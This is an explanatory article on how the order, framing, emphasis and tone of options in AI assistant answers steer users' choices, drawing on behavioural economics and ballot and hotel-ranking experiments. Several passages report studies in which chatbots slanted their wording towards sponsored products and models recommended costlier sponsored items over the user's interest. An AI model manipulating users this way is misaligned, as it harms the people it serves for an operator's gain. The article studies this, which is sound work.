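# How the order, framing and emphasis of options in AI assistant answers steer users' choices

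## What it means to steer a choice by how options are presented

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many requests for advice with a short list of options, such as three phone plans, four hotels or two treatments for a bad knee. The user's choice depends on both the options themselves and how the assistant presents them. Economists and psychologists studied this effect in menus, ballots and benefit forms well before chatbots existed. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) uses the term "choice architect" for anyone who organises the setting in which other people decide. Its examples include doctors who describe treatments and officials who place names on a ballot, and an assistant that lists options does similar work.

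Steering by presentation means influencing which option people choose without changing the options or saying anything false about them. A steering channel is any feature of the presentation that can have this effect. Five such channels matter for assistants.

### One answer, altered five times

Suppose a user asks about phone plans and the assistant replies:

> Three plans fit what you described. Arrow costs $25 a month, includes 10 GB of data and completes 97% of calls. Birch costs $35 a month, includes 30 GB and completes 98% of calls. Cedar costs $45 a month, includes 100 GB and completes 99% of calls.

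Each alteration below could tilt the answer towards Birch without touching a fact about any plan.

| Channel | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Answer order | Birch moves to the front. Every sentence about a plan keeps its wording. |
| Default-like placement | The answer opens with "My pick is Birch. The alternatives are Arrow and Cedar." |
| Attribute framing | Arrow now "drops 3% of calls". Birch and Cedar still "complete" theirs. |
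| Asymmetric elaboration | Birch gets extra clauses: "$10 less than Cedar", "three times Arrow's data", "one point more reliable than Arrow". |
| Tone | Birch is "a plan you can take with confidence". Arrow "might do" and Cedar "could work too". |

Of the five, attribute framing most clearly changes the presentation without changing the information, since 97% completed and 3% dropped are the same fact. The elaboration in the table also adds no new facts, but only because each added clause is arithmetic on figures already in the answer. When real assistants elaborate, they usually add facts, which makes it hard for researchers to tell whether the length or the new information changed the user's choice.

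"My pick" also adds a judgement, which a user who trusts the assistant may reasonably treat as evidence. A true default is what happens if the user does nothing, and a list in a chat window rarely has one, which is why the term here is "default-like". However, Thaler and colleagues expect a default to have a stronger effect when it comes with a suggestion that it is the normal or recommended course.

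Deployed products already use these features. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page current in December 2026, ChatGPT writes labels such as "Most popular" and "Budget-friendly" for some products. The labels are not verified, and "Budget-friendly" may mean only that reviewers often mention good value. The price in the initial response typically comes from the first merchant listed, which may not be the cheapest, so the order of merchants usually determines which price a shopper sees first.

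In ordinary prose, different ways of steering a choice also occur together. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search engine or a chatbot, and told some of the chatbots to promote certain titles. The chatbots with that instruction wrote 67 more words about a promoted book than about its rivals. They were also 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or dampening language to the rivals than to the promoted books. Elaboration and tone therefore changed together, and the choices people made after these conversations reflect the combined effect of both. Chatbots that only placed the promoted books first, with the original descriptions, showed almost no difference in language between promoted and other books.

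### The steering effect

The quantity of interest is a difference between two shares. For an option *j* and two presentations *p* and *p′* of the same options, the steering effect is

S<sub>j</sub>(p, p′) = P(choose j | p) − P(choose j | p′)

where P is the share of users who choose *j* after seeing that presentation. The unit is the percentage point. Nobody can meet the same choice fresh twice, so researchers normally estimate the effect by assigning people at random to *p* or *p′* and comparing the groups. Two consequences follow from the definition. The effects across all options add up to zero, because the shares must add up to 100% (with "none of these" counted as an option). And the effect describes a group: if a rewording draws some users to Birch and drives equally many away, the steering effect is zero although individual choices have changed.

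The following shares are invented to show what researchers might record if they presented the three plans in all six possible orders, each order to a separate random group of users.

| Order shown | Arrow | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow, Birch, Cedar | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Arrow, Cedar, Birch | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Birch, Arrow, Cedar | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Birch, Cedar, Arrow | 34% | 40% | 26% |
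| Cedar, Arrow, Birch | 37% | 28% | 35% |
| Cedar, Birch, Arrow | 35% | 32% | 33% |

If *p* is the order Birch, Arrow, Cedar and *p′* is Arrow, Birch, Cedar, the steering effect is 42 − 32 = +10 points for Birch, −8 for Arrow and −2 for Cedar.

The average advantage of first place can be found by comparing each plan's results when it is listed first with its results when it is not. Arrow averages 45% when first and 36% otherwise, Birch 41% and 30%, and Cedar 34% and 24%. The advantages are 9, 11 and 10 points, which average 10. Favouring an option because of its place in a list is called position bias. When the bias is towards the first places, as here, it is called a primacy effect.

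A researcher who had only the top row would greatly overestimate the effect of being listed first. Arrow is first in that row and has 46%, while the other two plans average 27%, but nearly half of that 19-point gap comes from Arrow's popularity. The top row also exaggerates Arrow's lead over Birch, which is 14 points there but about 5 over all six orders. In the third row, Birch leads by 4 points.

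The remedy is counterbalancing, or showing every option equally often in every position. Three of the six possible orders are enough (Arrow–Birch–Cedar, Birch–Cedar–Arrow, Cedar–Arrow–Birch), because they put each plan in each place once. On the invented figures, they give an advantage of 10.5 points instead of 10. But Birch comes directly after Arrow in two of the three lists and Arrow never comes directly after Birch, so the result still includes any effect of which plans are next to each other.

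Counterbalancing the order of options removes the effect of position from an average, but not from each individual choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, the agent chose the first product presented in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of those where other signals were weak. Balanced orders removed that lean from the pooled estimate, though the paper still describes the estimate as a balanced-order summary, not a measurement free of position. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Position cancelled out of every reported score, yet Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their answer on nearly half of the decisive pairs when the two options swapped places. Such pairs count as ties, which pull an order-sensitive model's scores towards 50% and make them less precise instead of biasing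 them towards one position.

Assistants often end a list with a line such as "It is your decision." The line is true, but it doesn't indicate how much the presentation steers the choice. In the invented table, every user was free to take any of the three plans, and the shares still moved by 10 points. If the line ends both *p* and *p′*, the difference in users' choices between them can still be large, small or zero. If it ends only one, it is another feature of the presentation whose effect would have to be measured.

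It is also not obvious which way such a line would push people. *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance* (Guéguen and Pascual, 2000) reports an experiment in which people who asked for money got it more often, and got more of it, when they added "but you are free to accept or to refuse". *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments on this phrase and found a medium-sized average increase in compliance (a standardised effect of 0.44). In the seven studies with a low risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40, so the phrase may do nothing. These experiments all tested requests, which differ from a list of phone plans.

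### Input order and answer order

An assistant usually gets the options it presents from a source such as search results, a retailer's database or the user's own message. The input order is the order in which the options reach the model, and the answer order is the order in which the user sees them. "Position bias" is used for reactions to either order, which causes much confusion. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025), for example, defines it as the influence of the order of candidates in the prompt on the resulting ranking, which doesn't involve a human's choice.

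People and models can react very differently to the order of options. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested how people and models chose between products. Listing a product first changed people's choices by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. It shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's choices 90 points towards that product and Claude 3.5 Haiku's 35 points away from it. Those models are old now, but a model's sensitivity to input order still can't be used to estimate a user's sensitivity to answer order.

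Still, an assistant can carry the order of its inputs into its answer, most crudely by copying it. Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants* reported from OpenAI's documentation that when ChatGPT's shopping features launched in spring 2025, the order of merchants came mainly from outside data providers, and ChatGPT did not re-rank them by price, shipping or return policy. OpenAI now says its ranking factors include availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller.

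The order in which a model receives options can also change how it ranks them. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) gave a fine-tuned Llama model lists of 25 films to rank for a user. They moved one film through all 25 input positions without changing its description or the rest of the list. For films without a recorded rating from the user, the average output rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst input positions. The difference was 0.06 in a version of the model built to ignore input order. The best positions were early-middle ones, not the very first. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), however, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked the correct item noticeably better when it was at position 1 of the input than at position 10 or 20.

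Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plan listed first in the input comes first in the answer 60% of the time, and each of the other two plans does so 20% of the time. With the 10-point first-place advantage from the table, being first in the input raises a plan's share of users' choices by about (0.60 − 0.20) × 10 = 4 points. This assumes that input order affects choices only by changing which plan comes first in the answer. If it also affects which plan gets the words "my pick", the total effect could be larger.

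### Three standards of neutrality

People who want a neutral assistant can mean at least three things by it, and an answer can satisfy one while failing another.

Equal treatment within a single answer means that each option gets the same template, about as many words, the same framing and the same tone, and none is marked as preferred. Four of the five channels can come close to this, but order cannot, because only one option can be first. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, make the general point that readers give most of their attention to the top places in a ranking, so a single ranking can turn tiny differences in relevance into large differences in attention. Equal treatment can also mislead. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn of "both-sidesism", in which presenting opposing views equally lends a weak one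 credibility it has not earned. Similarly, a phone plan without coverage at the user's home should not be described as favorably as the others.

Balance across users is measured over many answers. Biega and colleagues propose that, over a series of rankings, options should receive attention in proportion to their relevance, or equal attention where relevance should not count, as in their example of a candidate list on an election information website. Shuffling the order for each user is the simplest way to achieve this balance, but each user still sees only one order. In the invented figures, a user who sees Birch, Arrow, Cedar is 10 points more likely to choose Birch than one who sees Arrow, Birch, Cedar, even if the orders balance out across users.

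Thaler and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a school cafeteria, where children eat more of the food at the start and end of the line. Arranging the food at random is "in one sense neutral", they write, but it leaves children at some schools with worse diets than those at others. Copying what the children would choose "on their own" has a more basic problem. They may have no preference that is independent of the order, because the food has to be in some order and that order affects what they choose.

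A method that treats input positions more evenly can also make each user's list depend more on the order of the input. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had language models rank the same films after repeated shuffles of the input. One correction method gave films from every input position a more even chance of reaching the top five. With a small Llama model and lists of 25, however, the corrected rankings from different shuffles barely agreed. They scored 0.12, compared with 0.64 without the correction, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

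A presentation is independent of the assistant's own preference if that preference did not shape it. "Preference" here includes any interest that the operator has built in. One can test for independence by changing which option the assistant or its operator stands to gain from, keeping the options, the facts and the user the same, and seeing whether the presentation changes. OpenAI states a version of this as a principle called "answer independence", under which advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the commitment when the company began showing advertisements in February.

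The e-book experiment comes close to a direct test. Salvi and colleagues randomly chose one in five books to be sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to quality or a reader's taste. If the presentation had ignored sponsorship, readers should have chosen sponsored books about 20% of the time. They did so 26.8% of the time when sponsored books were listed first with their descriptions unchanged, and 61.2% of the time when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The 61.2% figure shows how strongly a model can steer choices when instructed to, not how often assistants do so without instructions.

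However, weaker pressure may be enough. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where the user's welfare conflicted with the company's revenue. In many of these conflicts, most of the models favoured the company. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that was almost twice as expensive as the alternative.

Political philosophers have a similar set of distinctions for the state. Patten separates neutrality of intentions, neutrality of effects and neutrality of treatment, which means that institutions accommodate rival ways of life equally. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify the first two, since intentions are hidden and outcomes are uncertain. Effects are easier to verify for assistants than for states, because a researcher can show thousands of people the same list in six different orders and count their choices.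 Whether assistants meet any of these standards when told to is an empirical question. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) provides early evidence that instructions may not be enough, since telling shopping agents to ignore position weakened position effects but did not remove them.

The same answer about phone plans can meet or fail the standards of independence and balance, depending on how the assistant chose the order. If the assistant lists plans from cheapest to most expensive for every user, the original answer meets the standard of independence, because the wording treats the plans alike and the ordering rule does not depend on the assistant's interests. It fails the standard of balance, because Arrow gets the advantage of first place with every user. If the assistant puts Arrow first because the operator earns a commission on it, the answer fails both standards. If the assistant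 shuffles the plans for each user and this order happens to come up, the answer is part of a practice that meets both.

A reader with only one answer can therefore judge little besides equal treatment. Checking the other two standards requires many answers or a change of incentive. Even careful scoring of the wording does not measure how much an answer steers users. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), judges labelled an answer "directive" if it told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. At most 3% of answers were directive when the assistant's stored memory about the user was neutral, compared with 15% to 55%, depending on the model, when there was an explicit request to keep things simple. Finding out how many users would have followed those recommendations requires testing with users.

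## Theories of why presentation changes choices

In the standard economic model, people choose from a set of options, and the order, wording or recommendation of those options doesn't affect the choice. Someone choosing among three phone plans who prefers Cedar to Birch and Birch to Arrow will take Cedar however an assistant lists them. If presentation does change choices, something in that model is wrong. People may stop reading before the end, weigh the same facts differently in different contexts, or treat the presentation as evidence about the plans. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things about which users a list would influence and what would remove the effect.

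### Stopping at the first acceptable option

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people often "satisfice", meaning that they settle for the first option that is good enough. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) turns this into an exact rule. The chooser takes the first option in the list that reaches a set threshold, or the last option if none does.

Suppose that 50% of users need at least 20 GB of data, 30% will pay at most $30 a month, and 20% find any plan acceptable. The plans cost $25, $35 and $45 and include 10, 30 and 100 GB, as before. If everyone reads from the top and stops at the first plan that qualifies, the shares are:

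| Order shown | Arrow | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow, Birch, Cedar | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Arrow, Cedar, Birch | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Birch first, the others in either order | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Cedar first, the others in either order | 30% | 0% | 70% |

Birch gains 20 points when it moves from second place to first, but loses 50 when it moves from second to third. A plan does well under satisficing if it comes before the rivals that the same users would accept. First place ensures this, but a lower place can be enough. Arrow keeps at least 30% in every order because users on a tight budget have no alternative. A user who wanted 20 GB for no more than $30 would find no plan acceptable and, under the rule, would end up with the last one listed.

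Rubinstein and Salant also prove that order only breaks ties for people whose choice never changes when an unchosen option is removed from the list. Such a person behaves as if they grade every option and then take either the first or the last of those with the top grade. Satisficers meet this condition with just two grades, acceptable and unacceptable, so ties are common. An assistant's ordering should therefore have the most effect on users who see little difference between the plans, and none on a user with a clear favourite.

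Under other rules in the same paper, order can affect choices even when readers don't stop early. A reader may treat an option's position as a sign of its popularity or relevance, as with search results. Another may judge the rest against the first option, or keep the best option so far and replace it only when a later one is better by some margin. These rules therefore predict order effects even in a three-line answer that every user reads to the end. A note reading "listed alphabetically" would help distinguish the explanations, because readers who took first place as a sign of quality should stop favouring it, while satisficers should still favour it.

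An option's position can also direct attention when people know the order is arbitrary. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with seven arbitrarily numbered papers and time to read only three. Of these students, 79% picked paper 1 and only 14% picked paper 5. About 39% picked papers 1, 2 and 3. The question was hypothetical, set a severe time limit, and concerned what to read, which comes before choosing. Limited attention should matter more when an assistant lists ten hotels than when it lists three phone plans, which take seconds to read.

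### Making the presentation part of the choice

*(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) offers a notation that covers more than lists. It describes a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is a frame, which is observable information that affects people's choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. If c(A, f) is the option a person chooses from A under frame f, presentation steers that person whenever c(A, f) differs from c(A, f′) for some other frame f′.

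One of their rules adds a bonus to the default option's value, and the person takes the default unless another option is worth more than that total. Suppose Arrow, Birch and Cedar have values of 1, 2 and 3, and the bonus is 1.5. Making Birch the default raises it to 3.5, which beats Cedar. Making Arrow the default raises it only to 2.5, so the person still takes Cedar. Under this rule, calling a plan "my pick" can change the user's choice when the plans are close in value, but not when the user finds that plan clearly worse.

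In the paper's rule for advertising, a person multiplies each option's value by the number of advertisements for it and chooses the option with the highest result. If Birch has a value of 4, Cedar 5 and a third option 3, the person chooses Cedar when each has one advertisement. A second advertisement for Birch raises its result to 8, so the person chooses Birch instead. This rule is the paper's nearest equivalent to asymmetric elaboration, but it counts repetitions and ignores the content of the extra words.

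Under the default rule, the same person buys Birch when Birch is the default and Cedar otherwise. An observer who records only the purchases, such as a company that keeps sales figures but not the wording of its assistant's answers, cannot tell which plan this person values more.

In *Contracts with Framing*, Salant and Siegel (2018) expect framing to make an option more attractive only temporarily, because buyers encounter the frame only at the point of sale. If they are right, a user could choose a favorably framed option in the chat and regret it when the first bill arrives. Researchers who counted only the choices made in the chat would not detect that regret.

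Salant and Rubinstein caution that information relevant to a rational assessment is not a frame, and their model excludes it. Much of what an assistant writes, including "my pick", is close to the boundary between framing and relevant information.

### Why people take the default

The bonus in the default rule describes an effect without explaining it. One possible cause is effort, since keeping a default requires no action. Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), largely removed this cause by letting people change their answer about organ donation with one mouse click. About twice as many people still agreed to donate when donation was the default as when they had to opt in. In a chat, naming another plan takes no more effort than naming the recommended one. Effort should matter only when the assistant acts on its own pick, for example by filling a shopping basket.

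A default may also become the reference point from which people count gains and losses. A user who starts from Birch sees Arrow as a loss of 20 GB and a gain of $10, and Cedar as a gain of 70 GB and a loss of $10. If losses weigh more than gains of the same size, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed, both options look worse than they would without a reference point.

The remaining explanation is implied endorsement. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) argue in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* that people read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. In their experiments, people who learned of a default inferred the policymaker's views from it. This inference had some basis, because people who favoured organ donation were more likely to choose it as the default. "My pick" makes the endorsement explicit, so its effect should depend on how much the user trusts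 the assistant. A researcher could tell users that the labelled plan was chosen at random, which should remove the effect of endorsement but could leave an effect of the reference point.

### Words with good and bad associations

*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two explanations of why people rate ground beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has better associations than "fat", and these associations influence the rating. The alternative is that readers infer that a person who mentions the fat probably thinks the beef has more of it than ordinary beef does.

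*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Leong and co-authors that tested whether the inference people draw from wording is enough by itself to produce a framing effect. One group rated a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and gave higher ratings after "made". A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs, and those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates than those who read "missed". A third group saw both figures, made and missed, together with an estimate from someone in the second group, and rated the player higher when that estimate came from a reader of the "made" version. The third group never saw one-sided wording, so the inference alone could reproduce the effect.

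A follow-up found a much smaller effect among people who knew basketball well, but the same people showed the usual effect for a medical treatment. Associations alone do not easily explain why expertise would protect people on only one subject. If inference is the main cause, "drops 3% of calls" should hurt Arrow most when it is the only plan in the answer, because users have less need to guess what is normal when 98% and 99% appear beside it. Any unpleasant association with "drops" would remain in both cases.

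Comparisons can imply a ranking too. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" presents boys as the standard. Holmes and colleagues found that people who were better at detecting such implications were more likely to judge the standard group as more skilled. People who named the sentence as an influence on their answer showed a smaller effect, but only when the sentence involved a stereotype they might want to reject. By the same logic, "Birch is as reliable as Cedar" could promote Cedar, even among users who notice the sentence.

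### Unpacking an option into details

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events. Each description has a certain support, roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A against its alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Unpacking a description into its parts tends to raise its support, because the parts remind people of possibilities that the general description left out.

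Suppose a user assigns a support of 4 to "Birch will cover heavy use" and 6 to "Birch will not cover heavy use", so the judged probability that it will is 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. The assistant then writes that Birch covers video calls, streaming on the train and working from a phone hotspot. If these details raise the first support to 6, the judged probability rises to 50%.

Under support theory, a detailed caveat such as "calls may drop in basements, on trains and in crowded stadiums" makes failure seem more likely than a general one such as "calls may sometimes drop". The theory therefore differs from the advertising rule that every extra mention helps. The choice of details also matters, since Sloman and co-authors showed in 2004 that unpacking a category into untypical examples can lower its judged probability. The theory concerns likelihood, so applying it to phone plans requires assuming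 that users pick the plan they think most likely to suit them.

### Attention to whatever stands out

Salience theories assume that people give extra weight to attributes that stand out in a comparison. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, use this idea to model a shopping assistant that shows each buyer two products. In the model, buyers give full weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, differs proportionally more between the two products, and a smaller weight, δ, to the other.

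An invented example shows how this can harm a buyer. Without the assistant, the shop offers only Cedar at $47 and Arrow at $25. The assistant can reach all three plans and correctly shortlists the two best for this buyer. Meanwhile, competition has lowered Cedar's price to $45. Price stands out in both comparisons, and δ is 0.5, so the buyer counts only half of what each plan is worth.

| Comparison | Plan | Monthly worth | Price | True gain | Perceived gain |
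|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | Cedar | $120 | $47 | $73 | $13 |
| Without the assistant | Arrow | $70 | $25 | $45 | $10 |
| With the assistant | Cedar | $120 | $45 | $75 | $15 |
| With the assistant | Birch | $105 | $35 | $70 | $17.50 |

The buyer switches from Cedar to Birch, even though Cedar is still the best plan, is on the shortlist and has become cheaper. The true gain falls from $73 to $70. Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox". In the market this example is based on, consumers as a group gain from the assistant, but some individuals lose. An agent that simply selected the best plan would avoid the distorted comparison.

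The harm here comes from changing the set of options, specifically which rival appears beside Cedar. Guo and colleagues do not model order or wording, but if salience works as they assume, wording could have a similar effect even when the options stay the same. If the answer emphasized the data allowances enough to make quality stand out, quality would get full weight and price half, and Cedar would beat Birch by $97.50 to $87.50. A clause such as "$10 less than Cedar" would draw attention back to price.

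It is less clear which differences attract attention. Guo and colleagues point out that related theories make opposite predictions. In one, people give an attribute more weight when the options differ more on it, while in another, a given difference counts for less when the spread is larger. Salience explanations therefore need an independent measure of what users noticed, because without one they can be made to fit almost any result after the fact.

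### The presentation as a message

Implied endorsement and the inference about beef are both examples of what psychologists call information leakage. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other, as with 97% of calls completed and 3% dropped. They are information equivalent only if a speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. Speakers seldom choose their wording at random, so logically equivalent descriptions may not be information equivalent.

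McKenzie and colleagues review evidence that speakers' wording reflects what they know and that listeners draw inferences from it. People describing a research team's record were more likely to describe it by its successes if they knew the team was strong. In another experiment, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half full. When the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup", they tended to hand over the one that had started full. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher apply the same reasoning to defaults in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, since someone has to choose the default too. The reasoning also extends to order if speakers usually begin with the option they like best.

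How much a cue should change a user's mind depends on the rule the assistant follows when giving it. Economists study a version of this problem as "Bayesian persuasion", which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) summarises. A sender commits to a rule for sending signals, and a receiver who knows the rule uses the signal to update their beliefs before acting. Suppose a user has no idea which of three plans is best, but knows that the assistant puts the best one first in 60% of its answers. The user should then give the first plan a 60% chance of being best and each of the others 20%. If the order is unrelated to quality, the user should give each plan a one-in-three chance.

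### Whether following the cue is an error

Psychologists have usually treated framing effects as irrational because they violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. McKenzie and colleagues reply that this principle assumes the wording carries no relevant information, which leakage contradicts. They say it also assumes that people have complete preferences, so that one option is normally best for them.

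The second assumption often fails because users have only a rough idea of what an option is worth to them. A user might value Cedar's extra 70 GB at somewhere between $5 and $15 a month, with no more exact figure in mind. Cedar costs $10 more than Birch, so that range doesn't settle which plan is better for this user. The user might then choose Birch after one presentation and Cedar after another, which is inconsistent, though neither choice is a mistake.

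Many people seem to share this tolerant view. When McKenzie and colleagues asked whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick", just over half of participants thought being influenced would be in the patient's interest. Arguments for and against description invariance made no significant difference to their answers.

McKenzie and colleagues defend the user's rationality, but their defence leaves open whether the steering is acceptable. If an operator's wording moves 1,000 undecided users from Birch to Cedar, those users together pay $10,000 more a month, even if none of them made a mistake. The defence is also weaker for someone who makes several related choices, because individually reasonable decisions can add up to a worse result. McKenzie and colleagues concede this, but doubt that it happens often outside the laboratory.

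### When nobody meant the cue

Speakers can leak information through their wording without intending to. A doctor who says "15% die" out of habit still reveals something about the treatment if doctors mostly use those words for poor treatments. The wording is useful as long as it correlates with something the listener cares about. A language model trained on human writing might pick up such habits, so its wording could be informative even if the model had no opinion to convey.

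An assistant may instead list merchants in the order that a data provider supplied, as ChatGPT's shopping features mostly did at launch. Reading the order as a ranking works well with human advisers but is a mistake here. In the three-plan example, a user who made this mistake would give the first plan a 60% chance of being best, when the right figure is 33%. Nobody has lied to the user, who has reasoned sensibly from a false belief about how the list was ordered.

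If an assistant serves interests that conflict with the user's, its cues may be deliberately misleading. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, had 73 pairs of students play a game in which one player chose a description and the other guessed what lay behind it. When both players scored for a correct guess, the descriptions were informative and the guessers used them. When the first player scored for wrong guesses, the descriptions stopped following a pattern and the guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from them. People can evidently discount a cue from an opponent. But the guessers received feedback during the game, whereas a chatbot user may never learn that the operator earns a commission or that another plan would have been better.

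### Whether any presentation can be neutral

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), argue that neutrality is often impossible. An employer with a savings plan must decide what happens to new staff who fill in no form. Enrolling them makes them more likely to participate than leaving them out does, and requiring everyone to decide has its own effects. Since someone has to pick an arrangement and every arrangement influences people, they conclude that the designer may as well ask which one leaves people better off.

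The argument that every presentation influences choices is hard to reject for order, but weaker for the four channels in which an assistant can treat the options almost equally. Even if all presentations have some influence, some can be less biased than others, judged by how equally they treat the options, whether their effects balance out across users, and whether they are independent of the assistant's own preference. A user who picks the first acceptable option may be swayed no more by a list sorted by commission than by a shuffled one, but the sorted list consistently favours the plans that pay the operator.

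Information leakage complicates the case for shuffling options. A user who takes first place as a recommendation will do so even when the order is random, so a shuffled list can be balanced across users and still mislead each of them. Whether it does depends on what users believe about the order, which can't be learned by inspecting the list.

The comparison also has no neutral baseline because, as in the school cafeteria, options are always presented in some way. Salant and Rubinstein's notation offers a partial substitute. If a user chooses Cedar over Birch under every frame, that ranking does not depend on how the assistant presents the plans. Salant and Rubinstein are reluctant, however, to infer people's well-being from their choices. For users without a settled ranking, the standards can show when a presentation favours the operator, but not which plan those users ought to have.

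## Field experiments on list order and defaults

If order mostly breaks ties, it should hardly affect a voter who knows the candidates, but it could easily sway one who has never heard of them. Researchers can check this outside the laboratory because some American states choose the order of names on the ballot at random.

### Candidates on a ballot

Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court struck down that rule, and the legislature replaced it with a lottery. Officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random, and the resulting sequence sets the order of surnames in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the name at the top moves to the bottom, so every candidate is listed first in some districts. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*,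 compared candidates' vote shares in the districts where they were listed first with their shares elsewhere. Their data cover 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. The table gives the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points of the vote (in party primaries, of that party's vote).

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
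| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

Being listed first on the ballot gains a major-party candidate about 2 percentage points in a primary but has no detectable effect in a general election. Voters in a general election can learn most of what they want to know about a Democrat or a Republican from the party label, but in a primary all of a party's candidates share the same label. Nonpartisan candidates gain from being listed first in both kinds of election, but the only nonpartisan office in the data is Superintendent of Education. Few voters follow that race closely, so the missing label may not be the only reason for the gain.

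Even when a lottery sets the ballot order, the districts being compared can differ by chance. An earlier analysis of the 2000 presidential election in California found that George W. Bush gained more than 9 points from being listed first instead of last. But with seven candidates, he held each ballot position in only 11 or 12 districts, and a single draw had set the order for all of them. Ho and Imai found that the share of registered Republicans varied across Bush's ballot positions in almost the same pattern as his vote, even though voters had registered before the election and ballot order could not have affected them. By chance, Bush was listed first in more heavily Republican districts. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other places instead of only the last, his gain shrank to about 1 point and was no longer statistically significant.

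Texas avoids this problem because each county randomizes its own ballot order. Darren Grant studied 24 statewide contests there in the 2014 primaries and runoffs. According to his abstract, quoted in *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018), moving from last to first raised a candidate's vote share by nearly 10 points in judicial races and other races far down the ballot. A few high-profile races were exceptions. The figure is larger than California's partly because it compares the top of the list with the bottom, not with the average of all other positions.

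Local elections usually give voters even less information. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, examined 7,846 California races for city councils, school boards and community college boards, in which the ballot shows no party and the order does not rotate. Candidates listed first won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if order made no difference. This 4.8-point gain is in the chance of winning, which can change much more than vote share when races are close.

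Being listed first helped candidates more when the list was longer. In races between two candidates, the one listed first won 53.1% of the time, 3.1 percentage points more than expected. In the 1,506 races with six or more candidates, the one listed first won 48.5% of the time by the study's counts, 8.9 points more than the expected 39.6%.

Satisficing, in which voters take the first acceptable candidates they reach, does not fully explain these results. When two or three seats are open, a satisficing voter still has a vote left on reaching the second name, so the first two candidates listed should do equally well. But candidates listed second were about 7 points less likely to win than those listed first. This argument assumes that voters know they have more than one vote, and Meredith and Salant found some evidence that they do. The first-place advantage was about the same whether or not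 a local election coincided with a statewide general election. It should have been larger when the elections coincided if it came mainly from people who turned out for the bigger races and knew nothing about the local ones.

*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) uses data from more than 29,000 Californian local elections from 1995 to 2021 and reports that candidates listed first still receive more votes.

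### Hotels on a travel site

A page of hotels resembles an AI assistant's answer more than a ballot does, because it describes each option and the reader has a personal stake in the choice. In 2012 and 2013, the travel site Expedia showed some visitors hotels in random order instead of its usual order of relevance. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 searches from eight months of this experiment, about a third of which returned hotels in random order. The average page listed 27 hotels.

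When hotels were listed in random order, those in the first five places were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than those in 21st place or lower. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20. About 4% of the hotels displayed got a click, so 6 points is a large difference.

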